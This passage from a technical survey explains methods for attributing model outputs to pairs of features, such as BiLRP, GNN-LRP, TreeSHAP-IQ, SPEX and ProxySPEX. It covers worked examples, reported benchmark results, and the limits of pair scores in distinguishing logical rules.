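2. Reduce the activations in the layer below, along some chosen direction, until neuron k just switches off. This is the root point.
3. Expand R_k around the root point. The neuron is linear from there to the actual activations, so the first-order terms add up to R_k, and each term belongs to one lower neuron.

The direction in step 2 determines the rule. Shrinking all activations in proportion gives the rule above. Shrinking activations with positive weights faster than the others gives the LRP-γ rule, which replaces each weight w with w + γ max(0, w) and so favors positive contributions. For example, a neuron with two inputs of 1 and weights 3 and −1 has an output of 2. With γ = 0, the inputs receive scores of 3 and −1. With γ = 1, the weights count as 6 and −1, and the inputs receive scores of 2.4 and −0.4, which also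 sum to 2.

### BiLRP for similarity scores

LRP scores single features. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) extends it to pairs of features for models that compare two inputs. Such a model turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures similarity by the dot product of the two embeddings. Each term of the dot product multiplies a number from one embedding by a number from the other, so the mixed derivatives between the two inputs don't vanish, even in a ReLU network.

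BiLRP performs a second-order expansion at each layer and passes relevance from pairs of neurons to pairs of neurons below. With the root points that Eberle and colleagues choose, only the product terms remain. A deep network has far too many pairs of neurons to store, but they prove that the same scores come from ordinary LRP:

R(i, i′) = Σ over m of LRP_m(x)_i × LRP_m(x′)_i′

Here LRP_m(x)_i is the relevance of feature i of input x for the m-th number in the embedding. The method runs LRP once per embedding number for each input, multiplies the results and adds the products.

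Suppose the embedding is (x1 + x2, x2) and the inputs are A = (1, 1) and B = (1, 0). Their embeddings are (2, 1) and (1, 0), so the similarity is 2. For the first embedding number, LRP assigns relevance 1 and 1 to A's features, and 1 and 0 to B's. The second number is zero for B, so it adds nothing to the similarity.

| | B, feature 1 | B, feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, feature 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, feature 2 | 1 | 0 |

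The cells sum to the similarity, as they do for any ReLU network without biases. In this linear case, they also equal the Möbius coefficients for a baseline of zeros.

A score of 1 here means that two parts match, adding 1 to the similarity. It doesn't mean that the similarity requires both, since the similarity is still 1 without feature 1 of A. The table also has no cells for two features of the same input, so it cannot show how the embedding combines them. For example, if the embedding is a single number and both inputs are (1, 1), that number could be min(x1, x2) (an AND), max(x1, x2) (an OR), or the average of x1 and x2. In all three cases, the four cross-input pairs each score 1/4 if LRP splits ties equally.

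### Tests and a medical use

With γ = 0, BiLRP is equivalent to multiplying the second derivative by the two feature values, a method called Hessian × Product. Eberle and colleagues compared the two on a network that counts matches between two sequences of six digits, where the correct explanation is the matches. Hessian × Product added spurious negative scores, and BiLRP with γ = 0.09 reduced them considerably.

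*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) ran a similar test on language. It trained a BERT model to count the nouns that two sentences share, then measured how closely each method's scores agreed with the true noun matches, on a scale where 1 is perfect. BiLRP reached 0.81, a direct comparison of word embeddings 0.67, and Hessian × Product 0.62. Some of BiLRP's shortfall may come from the model's own errors, since its counts on new sentences had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true counts. BiLRP also needs special rules for transformers. These treat the attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others, as constants, so the scores do not explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

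Vasileiou and Eberle then explained the similarity scores for all 1,379 sentence pairs in the test set of a standard similarity benchmark. The scores from one version of BERT that wasn't trained for the task had a rank correlation of 0.20 with human ratings. These scores came largely from matching nouns with nouns, but also with verbs and with the marker that ends a sentence. That marker has no meaning of its own, which helps explain the low correlation.

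Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used BiLRP to find models that are right for the wrong reasons. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on embeddings from PubMedCLIP, a version of the image-text model CLIP adapted to medical images. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%, but it flagged 10 of the 25 negative scans (40%) from one of the two data sources as COVID-19. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP matched pairs of positive scans by the text annotations printed on them, and negative scans from the same source are hard to distinguish from positive ones on that basis.

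This link between text and errors is an interpretation of a few example pairs, but the same study tested a similar finding in the original CLIP by intervention. BiLRP indicated that CLIP matched two garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of the pictures. The accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when Kauffmann and colleagues put a logo on every image. When they then removed the internal features that responded most to text, accuracy on these images rose to 85.0%. The logo made almost no difference (74.8% and 74.5%) for SimCLR, a model that BiLRP had shown to match the trucks themselves.

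### Captions and images

CLIP uses separate networks, or encoders, for text and images. In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) derive pair scores for such models from the pair difference. They treat the whole image and the whole caption as two features, with a black image and a caption of padding tokens as the baseline. As in the two-feature case, the pair difference is a double integral of the mixed derivative. Because each encoder processes only its own input, the integral splits into one factor for the image and one for the caption. Each factor is an integrated Jacobian, the table of an encoder's first derivatives, averaged as in integrated gradients. Multiplying the two tables and the changes in the features gives a score for every combination of image patch and word. The scores sum to the pair difference,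 apart from numerical error. Their sum approximates the similarity itself only if the black image and the padding caption have almost no similarity to anything.

The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes that BiLRP has the same product form but gets its two tables from propagation rules. Integrated Jacobians don't need these rules, but they still depend on the baseline.

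Moeller and colleagues found that CLIP models match words to the corresponding objects and lower the similarity score for mismatches. This ability varies widely between kinds of object and is worse on images unlike the training data. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses the same scores to predict which parts of a scene people look at when they hear a sentence. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) instead takes a game-theoretic approach, using a weighted form of the Banzhaf interaction index. This index is also defined for two words of the same caption, which a table of matches between caption and image leaves out.

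### Walks through a graph network

A graph neural network makes predictions about connected items, called nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule or the words in a parse tree. In each layer, every node collects values from its neighbors and itself and processes them with a small network. The connections therefore enter the calculation once per layer, and the output contains products of several connections.

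Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, use this structure in GNN-LRP, which assigns relevance to walks. A walk is a sequence with one node for each layer, including the input. The method takes the output's relevance at a node in the top layer and uses LRP to find the part that came from a particular node one layer below. It then divides that part in the same way, down to the input. With two nodes, A and B, and two layers above the input, there are eight walks, from A→A→A to B→B→B.

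The score of a set of nodes is the total relevance of all walks that stay inside it. In a linear network where every connection, weight and input is 1, each of the eight walks has relevance 1 and the output is 8. The sets {A} and {B} each score 1, and {A, B} scores 8. The joint part is 8 − 1 − 1 = 6, the total of the six walks that visit both nodes. Grouping walks by the exact set of nodes they visit gives numbers that add up in the same way as Möbius coefficients. In a network with ReLU units, however, these numbers are only estimates, because GNN-LRP uses the activations from the full graph, while removing nodes could switch some neurons on or off.

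These sums lose information about how the network combined the nodes. Information passes from A to B in the second layer in the walk A→A→B, from A to B in the first layer in A→B→B, and from B to A in the first layer in B→A→A. All three walks count toward {A, B}, and walks of opposite sign can cancel. Schnake and colleagues give an example in which order matters. They treat an image classifier as a graph network on a grid of pixels, and it recognizes a dumbbell partly by the arm holding it. A score for the pair would show only that both were involved. The walks also show that the middle layers detect the arm and the dumbbell separately, and that only the last block of layers joins them, near the wrist.

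For a two-layer sentiment model, GNN-LRP identified "boring pictures" as negative and "the best movies" as positive. It also revealed a bias in the model, which treated the name "Hugh Grant" as positive and "Sandra Bullock" as negative. The model missed the sarcasm in another sentence, and the relevant walks were too short to connect the words that expressed it.

Schnake and colleagues tested the scores by adding nodes to a graph or removing them in the order each method gave. Across seven models and both tasks, GNN-LRP came first in 13 of 14 comparisons. This count includes the two molecule models, where GNN-LRP is identical to a simpler gradient version. GNNExplainer, which searches for the most important connections, did slightly better at adding words in the sentiment model (20.23 against 20.05).

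The number of walks grows exponentially with the network's depth. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) defines a walk in a network with L layers as a sequence of L + 1 nodes, so a three-layer network has up to 160,000 walks on a graph with 20 nodes. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) presents a polynomial-time search for the most relevant walks. The search is exact for walks through individual neurons and approximate for walks through nodes.

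### Why a model is uncertain

A common way to measure a model's uncertainty is to train several networks on the same task and take the variance of their predictions. Variance involves squares, so it contains products of features even if no single network's prediction does. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) use an ordinary single-feature method to score the features for each network's prediction, then compute the covariance of these scores across networks. The covariance matrix has an entry for each pair of features, and its entries sum to the variance if each network's scores sum to its prediction.

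If two networks compute x1 + x2 and −x1 − x2, then at the input (1, 1) their scores are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), their predictions are 2 and −2, and the variance of the predictions is 4. All four cells of the table are 1. If the networks instead compute x1 − x2 and x2 − x1, both predict 0 and the variance is zero. The diagonal cells are still 1, but the off-diagonal cells are −1 and cancel them. All four networks are additive, so the pair scores here describe how the networks disagree and are not evidence that the features interact in any of them.

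Bley and colleagues tested this on seven tabular datasets with ten networks each. They removed features in order of their scores and tracked the remaining uncertainty, so lower numbers in the table are better. Dropout refers to a second experiment, in which they made ten variants of one network by switching off random neurons.

| Method | Ten networks | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of LRP scores, diagonal only | 0.269 | 0.354 |
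| Covariance of LRP scores, with pair terms | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| Ordinary LRP | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.303 | 0.438 |

The version that does best in the benchmark discards the pair terms. Bley and colleagues suggest that these terms are hard to divide between single features and become unreliable as the input changes. The benchmark therefore supports the covariance approach but provides little evidence about the accuracy of the pair scores.

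A study of German electricity prices is more informative about pairs. On three stormy days in February 2020, the networks' predictions of the next day's prices differed widely. The pair of high renewable production and low demand had a strong positive score around midnight. Bley and colleagues therefore examined the difference between demand and renewable production. Over the whole month, uncertainty tended to be higher when that difference was small.

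### Dependence on the propagation rules

The choice of rule affects pair scores even more than single scores, because BiLRP multiplies two sets of single scores. Suppose the neuron with weights 3 and −1 is the whole embedding. Comparing the input (1, 1) with itself then gives a similarity of 4. With γ = 0, the four pair scores are 9, −3, −3 and 1. With γ = 1, they are 5.76, −0.96, −0.96 and 0.16. Both sets sum to 4, so we can't use conservation to choose between them. For an image network, Eberle and colleagues lowered γ from 0.5 in the early layers to 0 in the last ones.

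Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that the Taylor derivation doesn't settle the choice either. For ReLU networks, they prove that root points that stay fixed under small changes of a layer's input produce a form of gradient × input, the noisy method that LRP was meant to improve on. If the root points vary with the input, the theory can justify any explanation. The usual rules also break the theory's assumption that each root point lies in the same linear region of the network as the input. In a small random network with γ = 1, only 38.7% of root points passed a basic test of this assumption.

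The criticism weakens the claim that LRP scores are reliable because they come from Taylor's theorem. The results on digits, nouns and logos are unaffected, and they are better reasons to trust a particular set of rules on a similar model. For a new type of network, someone has to choose the rules again and repeat such tests. LRP and its extensions also require access to the weights and activations of every layer, so they cannot explain a model available only through an online service, whereas Shapley-based scores require only the model's outputs.

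## Computing pair scores for trees, networks and language models

Shapley-based pair scores require only a model's outputs, but a great many of them. With d features, there are 2^d values of v and d(d − 1)/2 pairs.

| Features | Values of v | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 45 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 435 |
| 1,000 | about 10^301 | 499,500 |

A model with 30 features has only 435 pair scores, but computing one of them exactly requires averaging over 2^28 contexts, or about 268 million. At 1,000 model runs per second, computing all 2^30 values of v would take about twelve days. Interventional removal with 100 background cases would take 100 times as long.

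For up to 20 features, turning the values into scores is no longer the slow step. Kim and Lee compute exact Faith-Shap scores from all 1,048,576 values of a 20-feature model in under ten seconds. The Faith-Shap correction to a Möbius coefficient depends only on the sizes of two sets, so their algorithm can go through the features one at a time and keep just two counts. The exact mode of the shapiq package, which they used for comparison, builds a table with 4^d entries, which would take about 8.8 terabytes for 20 features. But their algorithm still needs every value of v, and collecting them would take 24 days with a language model that takes two seconds per run. Faster methods have to reduce the number of runs, either by using the model's structure or by making assumptions about v.

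### Exact scores in decision trees

Decision trees have a structure that makes exact scores cheap. Each leaf contributes its value only if the input meets every condition on the path to it. As in SHAP, a split on a missing feature follows both branches, weighted by their shares of the training data. For a set S of known features, a single leaf then contributes

r × Π over all j in S of q_j

Here r is the leaf's value times the shares of all branches on its path. The factor q_j is 0 if the input violates a condition on feature j. Otherwise, it is 1 divided by the product of the shares of the branches that test j, which cancels those shares in r. If the path doesn't test feature j, q_j is 1.

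In the fever-and-cough model, only one leaf has a nonzero value, 80, and each of the two branches leading to it has a share of 1/2. This gives r = 20 and q = 2 for both symptoms, so the output is 20 with no symptom known, 40 with one and 80 with both, as before. The pair difference for one leaf is also a product:

r × (q_i − 1) × (q_j − 1) × Π over all k in S of q_k

For fever and cough it is 20 × 1 × 1 = 20. If the path doesn't test one of the two features, a factor is zero, so only leaves whose paths test both features contribute to a pair's score.

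The remaining task is to average over contexts. The Shapley interaction index (SII) gives all contexts of the same size the same weight, so the algorithm needs only the sum of their products. If the path also tests features k and l, these sums are the coefficients of

(q_k + y)(q_l + y) = q_k q_l + (q_k + q_l) y + y²

With 20 other features on the path, 21 coefficients replace about a million contexts. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, in *Beyond TreeSHAP*, turn this into an algorithm called TreeSHAP-IQ, which computes all scores in one pass through each tree:

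1. At every split, update the factor q of the feature that the split tests.
2. Combine the factors on each path into a polynomial.
3. For each pair, divide out the factors of its two features, weight the remaining coefficients by context size, and multiply by (q_i − 1)(q_j − 1).
4. Add the results over all leaves and trees.

TreeSHAP-IQ's runtime for all pairs is proportional to the number of leaves, the depth of the tree and d − 1. The older TreeSHAP method of Lundberg and colleagues uses the recursive axiom to get pair scores from Shapley values. The two methods have similar runtimes for pairs, but TreeSHAP-IQ also handles larger sets and other indices. It was about 10,000 times faster than naive computation on credit data with 20 features, but no faster on housing data with 8.

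TreeSHAP-IQ can also use interventional removal, but the computation it needs then grows with the number of background cases, and Muschalik and colleagues recommend a specialized algorithm instead.

### Sampling, regression and tree surrogates

For other models, SHAP-IQ estimates the scores from random sets of features. It runs the model once on each sampled set and uses the output for every pair. For each pair, it keeps the output's sign if the set contains both features or neither, and flips it if the set contains only one. It then multiplies the result by the weight of the corresponding context, divides by the probability of drawing the set, and averages over all samples.

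The estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. Suppose v is an AND of two features plus a constant of 10, so its four values are 10, 10, 10 and 11, and the pair difference is 1. If all four sets are equally likely, the samples are 40, −40, −40 and 44. Their average is 1, but after 1,000 samples the typical error is still 1.3. Subtracting v(∅) first removes the constant, but large single-feature effects cause the same problem. Thies and colleagues prove that the variance for pairs is at most proportional to d divided by the number of samples. For triples, the bound grows with d².

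Regression avoids much of this noise by fitting a formula with single and pair terms to the sampled outputs. KernelSHAP-IQ fits the single-feature scores first, then fits the pair scores to the part of the outputs that those scores don't explain. Regression is difficult with many features because a reliable fit usually needs more model runs than there are unknown scores. There are 465 single and pair scores for 30 features and 500,500 for 1,000.

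Thies and colleagues' ProxySHAP uses a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original. It trains boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict v(S) from the list of features in S. It then calculates the trees' exact pair scores. An optional correction applies SHAP-IQ to the difference between the model and the surrogate, which is usually much smaller than v and therefore less noisy.

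Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude, and it remained usable with more than 1,000 features. The correction helped with small inputs but sometimes made the scores worse with large ones. For pairs, Thies and colleagues recommend the correction when there are fewer than 30 features or when the number of runs is far larger than d. Many of the tabular test models were themselves boosted trees, which may favor a tree surrogate, but ProxySHAP also had lower errors on transformers and graph networks.

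### What shapiq makes routine

The shapiq package includes TreeSHAP-IQ, KernelSHAP-IQ, SHAP-IQ and several other estimators, and it can also calculate scores exactly for small inputs. For a tabular model with ten features, users can get exact scores for several indices without programming an algorithm, but they still have to choose the index and the removal rule.

*How do features act in an individual prediction* tested several methods on seven functions of eight features with known interactions. It fitted three kinds of model to noisy data from these functions and explained 20 cases in each of five repetitions. Precision in the table is the share of the k highest-scoring pairs that really interact, where k is the total number of interacting pairs. The times are for computing all pair scores for one case.

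| Model | n-Shapley values from shapiq | Exact tree scores | H-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.944 (1.8 s) | 0.906 (0.26 s) | 1.00 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.943 (0.20 s) | 0.912 (0.01 s) | 0.54 |
| Neural network | 0.948 (0.09 s) | not applicable | 0.15 |

The exact tree scores labelled "TreeSHAP-IQ" in the study were computed with the older TreeSHAP method. At order 2, n-Shapley values and TreeSHAP rank pairs by the same index, SII, and both were computed exactly, so the gap in precision must come from the value function v. The n-Shapley values used interventional removal with 100 background cases, while the tree scores used the branch shares. The tree scores were also perfectly repeatable, whereas the n-Shapley scores of true pairs varied by about 31% when the background cases changed.

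The H-statistic, which Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu introduced in 2008, measures how much of two features' joint effect across a dataset their separate effects don't explain. It doesn't score individual predictions, so its column refers to a single ranking per model. On that task, the other two methods had a precision of 1.00 for every model they apply to. The H-statistic probably did worse because it is a ratio, which can be large for two features that barely affect the output. It also took about 110 seconds per random forest.

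### Two contexts per pair

Archipelago, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu presented in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (2020), reduces the number of model runs by testing each pair in only two contexts, with all other features absent and with all of them present. It ranks the pairs by the average of the two squared pair differences. Then it merges overlapping pairs into groups and gives each group the score v(group) − v(∅).

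Testing all pairs takes d² + d + 2 model runs, which is 932 for 30 features instead of a billion. Squaring the differences prevents positive and negative ones from canceling, so Archipelago detects the pairs in a majority vote of three, which have an SII of zero. However, squaring also removes their sign, and the group scores don't restore it, since an AND and an OR of two features both have a group score of 1.

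Archipelago also misses interactions that occur only when some but not all of the other features are present. Suppose features 1 and 2 form an AND that works only if exactly one of features 3 and 4 is present. The pair difference for features 1 and 2 is zero in both of Archipelago's contexts, while their SII is 1/3. Archipelago and SII both miss the interactions in a majority vote of five features, because the pair differences are zero in Archipelago's two contexts and cancel across the remaining contexts in SII.

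In the study of eight-feature functions, the study's own method tests each pair only with all other features present. It reached a precision of 0.86 to 0.91 on the fitted models. The study attributes the gap between this method and n-Shapley values mainly to sampling noise when several interactions occur at once. Testing each pair in one context was therefore usually enough for these functions, most of which contain only one or two interacting pairs.

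### SPEX: decoding a few strong interactions

For a text of 1,000 words, even Archipelago needs about a million model runs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, reduce this to about 43,000 by assuming that only a few interactions are strong. They write v as a Boolean Fourier transform:

v(S) = Σ over all T of (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T)

Each Fourier coefficient F(T) multiplies a term that changes sign whenever a feature in T is added or removed. For a pair, 4F(ij) is the Banzhaf interaction index. Fourier coefficients are less sensitive to noise than Möbius coefficients because they average over all outputs, while the Möbius coefficient of a set of ten features adds and subtracts 1,024 individual outputs.

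SPEX searches for the large coefficients in four steps:

1. Draw eight random groups of features. For each of the 256 ways to choose some of these groups, run the model on the features that belong to an odd number of the chosen groups.
2. Apply a Fourier transform to the 256 outputs. This yields 256 numbers, each the sum of many coefficients F(T). If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one of them.
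3. Repeat the runs with certain features flipped, so that those present become absent and vice versa. F(T) changes sign if T contains an odd number of flipped features, so the pattern of signs identifies T.
4. Do all this for three different draws of groups. Subtract each coefficient found from the other sums that contain it, which may expose further coefficients.

Step 3 needs few repetitions because the number of flips grows only with the logarithm of d. For example, we can identify one feature out of eight with three flips. We number the features from 0 to 7 in binary and flip all features with a 1 in the first digit, then those with a 1 in the second, then those with a 1 in the third. The three signs give the digits of the feature's number. SPEX identifies larger sets in the same way, using an error-correcting code. It can identify a set if the number of features in it plus the number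 of wrong signs is at most five.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX with DistilBERT on film reviews, and with a small Llama model on two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. The features were sentences in HotpotQA and words in the other two datasets. The table shows how well each explanation predicted the model's output on random subsets of the input. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap are of order 2.

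| Task and inputs | Model runs, up to | SPEX | LIME | SHAP | Faith-Banzhaf | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 27,648 | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Reviews, 512–1,013 words | 43,008 | 0.73 | 0.61 | −4.78 | | |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 27,648 | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 43,008 | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 | | |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 27,648 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
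| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 31,488 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 | | |

The empty cells mark inputs too long for methods that score every pair. SPEX beats the single-feature methods throughout, but it only slightly outperforms Faith-Banzhaf and does worse in one row. The test also favors SPEX and Faith-Banzhaf over Shapley-based scores, because random subsets usually contain about half the features, while the Shapley weights emphasize very small and very large sets. For up to 14 features, running the model on every subset takes fewer runs than SPEX specifies.

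Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people, then asked a small Llama model whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. The model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX showed that many words in the last sentence, about not having stretched, pushed the model toward the wrong answer. To test this explanation, they deleted the sentence, and accuracy rose to 20.8%, even though the sentence gives a further reason not to pull the lever.

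### ProxySPEX: fewer runs through hierarchy

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) also assume that strong interactions contain smaller strong interactions. If three words matter jointly, some pairs and single words among them should matter too. They checked this on 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They took each set of features with one of the largest Fourier coefficients, removed one feature at a time, and found that the smaller set also had one of the largest coefficients more than 80% of the time.

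Boosted trees suit this pattern because they split on one feature at a time and can build a joint effect on top of a single-feature effect. ProxySPEX runs the language model on random subsets of the input, trains boosted trees on the outputs, and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients. It keeps only the largest coefficients, and about 200 were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs on reviews of 256 to 512 words and image-caption pairs of 60 to 85 features. It took about a third of SPEX's total time on the reviews and a fifth on the image-caption pairs. Across four datasets, its explanations were about 15% to 25% more faithful than those of LASSO, a linear method that keeps only the most useful single features. Butler and colleagues could not compare it with Faith-Shap or Shapley-Taylor on such long inputs.

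They also applied it to attention heads in a language model. The features were the 96 heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and v(S) was the model's accuracy on 120 history questions with only the heads in S active. Collecting 5,000 values of v(S) took about two and a half hours. When they used the scores to choose which heads to remove, the model was more accurate on new questions than when they used LASSO. It was also more accurate than with the best of 5,000 random selections.

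An XOR violates the hierarchy assumption. When a random subset contains each of two features with probability 1/2, the average output of their XOR is 1/2 whether or not the first feature is present. Splitting on that feature first therefore doesn't improve the fit, so the training algorithm has no basis for choosing the split. Butler and colleagues confirmed the problem with an artificial function made of ten random five-feature interactions and no smaller ones. Boosted trees performed poorly on it, even though it has only ten nonzero coefficients.

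### Tensor-network surrogates

A tensor network stores a huge table as many small, linked tables. For molecules, Heidari and Rabusseau assign one small table to each atom and link the tables along the chemical bonds. The size of a link limits how much information about interactions can pass through it. After fitting the network to a sample of values of v, they can calculate all single and pair scores without running the model again.

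For graphs of up to 20 atoms in Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules, the cosine similarity between the method's scores and exact ones was 0.993 for single atoms and 0.969 for pairs, where 1 means perfectly proportional scores. The method needed 10 to 100 times fewer model runs than SHAP-IQ and permutation sampling. But training the surrogate is slow. In one comparison, a single explanation took 198 seconds, while GraphSHAP-IQ, an exact method for graph networks, took 12. The surrogate was faster on average only after about 20 to 50 repeated calculations for the same molecule. With a smaller training budget on a graphics processor, it was faster after five.

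Any surrogate's errors can also be larger in pair scores than in v. If every value of v is off by at most ε, a pair difference can be off by as much as 4ε because it combines four values. A surrogate can therefore predict the outputs well and still give inaccurate values for small pair scores. Linking the tables along bonds assumes that interactions are mostly local, and two distant parts of a molecule that act together may require much larger links. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) uses a binary tree of tables instead, which doesn't require the input to be a graph. It trains one surrogate for each group of 100 similar cases, so the cases share the computation needed for training.

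### How safe is the assumption that few interactions matter?

Several results support the assumption. Muschalik and colleagues calculated exact scores up to order 7 for one case in the German credit data and found that interactions of more than five features had almost no effect. SPEX needed an average of only 86 coefficients for reviews of 512 to 1,013 words. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found that most interactions were close to zero across several language models and datasets. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reproduced the outputs for all masked versions of an input with little error, using only the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions.

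Three percent of all possible interactions is still about 31 for ten features and over 31,000 for twenty. The evidence for hierarchy is also selective, because Butler and colleagues measured it on explanations from SPEX, which finds only sparse interactions. Those explanations had an R² above 0.9, but on long DROP passages SPEX's R² was only about 0.5. The unexplained half of the variance could come from many weak interactions or from strong ones that SPEX failed to find.

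Whether v is sparse also depends on whether it is written with Möbius or Fourier coefficients. An AND of ten words has one nonzero Möbius coefficient but 1,024 nonzero Fourier coefficients, each equal to 1/1,024 or −1/1,024. SPEX would have to find all of them, including those for sets of more than five words. Missing them would barely change the result of a test on random subsets, because only one subset in 1,024 contains all ten words. If other words also influence the output, an explanation could have a high R² but omit the AND, even when the AND is the main reason for the prediction on the full text. Testing the explanation on the full text and on versions with only a few words removed would reveal the error.

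## Which logical rules pair scores can and cannot tell apart

Logical rules make a good test for pair scores because the truth table specifies exactly what the model does. Suppose every feature is 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline, and the model returns 0 when no feature is present. Two features then allow eight possible rules, but their pair differences take only four values.

| Pair difference | Rules |
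|---|---|
| +1 | AND |
| 0 | "x1", "x2", and the rule that always returns 0 |
| −1 | OR, "x1 and not x2", "x2 and not x1" |
| −2 | XOR |

The pair score alone identifies only AND and XOR. The single-feature scores distinguish the other rules, as they did earlier for OR and "x1 and not x2".

### Five rules on three features

This is no longer true with three features. The next table gives the output of five rules that treat all features alike. Parity returns 1 if an odd number of features is present. The last rule adds 1/3 for each feature present, so it is not a logical rule.

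| Features present | AND | Majority | OR | Parity | One third each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All five return 1 when every feature is present, so symmetry and efficiency give each feature a Shapley value of 1/3 in every column.

The pair scores use the pair difference without the third feature and with it. For majority, these differences are 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Two votes make a majority together, but either is enough once the third vote is present. For parity, the differences are 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 and 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. The Shapley interaction index (SII) gives each difference weight 1/2, so they cancel for both rules. Shapley-Taylor gives weight 2/3 to the difference without the third feature and 1/3 to the difference with it, so they don't cancel.

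| Scores | AND | Majority | OR | Parity | One third each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| SII, pair | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap, single | −1/6 | 1/3 | 5/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap, pair | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor, single | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Shapley-Taylor, pair | 1/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 | 0 |

For three features, SII and Faith-Shap assign the same scores to a majority vote, a parity check and a plain sum, with 1/3 for each feature and no interactions. Yet adding a feature never lowers the output of a majority vote and always reverses the output of a parity check. A user who reads these scores would assume the model is a sum.

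Shapley-Taylor separates these three rules but gives majority the same scores as AND, and OR the same scores as parity. It computes each single-feature score with no other features present and assigns the rest of the output to pairs. For a rule that treats all features alike, the scores therefore depend only on the output with one feature and the output with all of them. This weakens the argument by Dhamdhere and colleagues that Shapley-Taylor is the better index for majority votes, because the credit it gives to pairs would be the same if the vote had to be unanimous.

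### The direction that the scores lose

Three features have three single scores and three pair scores, but v has seven unknown values. Six linear equations cannot determine seven unknowns, so some change to v leaves every score the same.

With three features, Shapley values and SII stay the same if we add a number c to v for every set of one feature and subtract c for every set of two. In the Shapley value of feature 1, the contribution to the empty set rises by c and has weight 1/3. The contributions to {2} and {3} each fall by 2c and have weight 1/6. The contribution to {2, 3} rises by c and has weight 1/3. The total change is c/3 − 2c/3 + c/3 = 0. The two differences that SII averages for each pair change by −3c and +3c, which cancel. If we start from majority, c = 1/3 produces the plain sum and c = 1 produces parity. Order-2 Faith-Shap can't distinguish these functions either, since it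 coincides with n-Shapley values on three features.

Shapley-Taylor scores miss a different change: they stay the same if v changes by the same amount for all three sets of two features. Adding 1 to v for those sets turns AND into majority and parity into OR, so the scores cannot distinguish AND from majority, or parity from OR.

How many rules an index fails to distinguish depends on which change to v leaves its scores the same. There are 128 true/false rules on three features that return 0 when no feature is present. Two of them can have the same Faith-Shap scores only if one returns 0 for all single features and 1 for all pairs, and the other does the reverse. Majority has the same scores as parity, and "exactly two" has the same scores as "exactly one", so four rules are affected. Shapley-Taylor gives the same scores to any two rules that differ only in returning 0 or 1 for all pairs,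 which affects 32 of the 128. The two sets of scores together determine v completely, because the joint effect of all three features is six times the difference between the Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores of any single feature. For majority, this gives 6 × (0 − 1/3) = −2, and for parity 6 × (1 − 1/3) = 4.

### Votes among more features

On larger inputs, pair scores also cannot tell apart whole families of ordinary rules. One example is votes among eleven features that pass if at least k of them are present.

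| Rule | SII, pair | Shapley-Taylor, single | Shapley-Taylor, pair | Faith-Shap, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 (OR) | −1/10 | 1 | −2/11 | −1/22 |
| At least 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/55 | −2/55 |
| At least 6 | 0 | 0 | 1/55 | 0 |
| At least 10 | 0 | 0 | 1/55 | 2/55 |
| All 11 (AND) | 1/10 | 0 | 1/55 | 1/22 |

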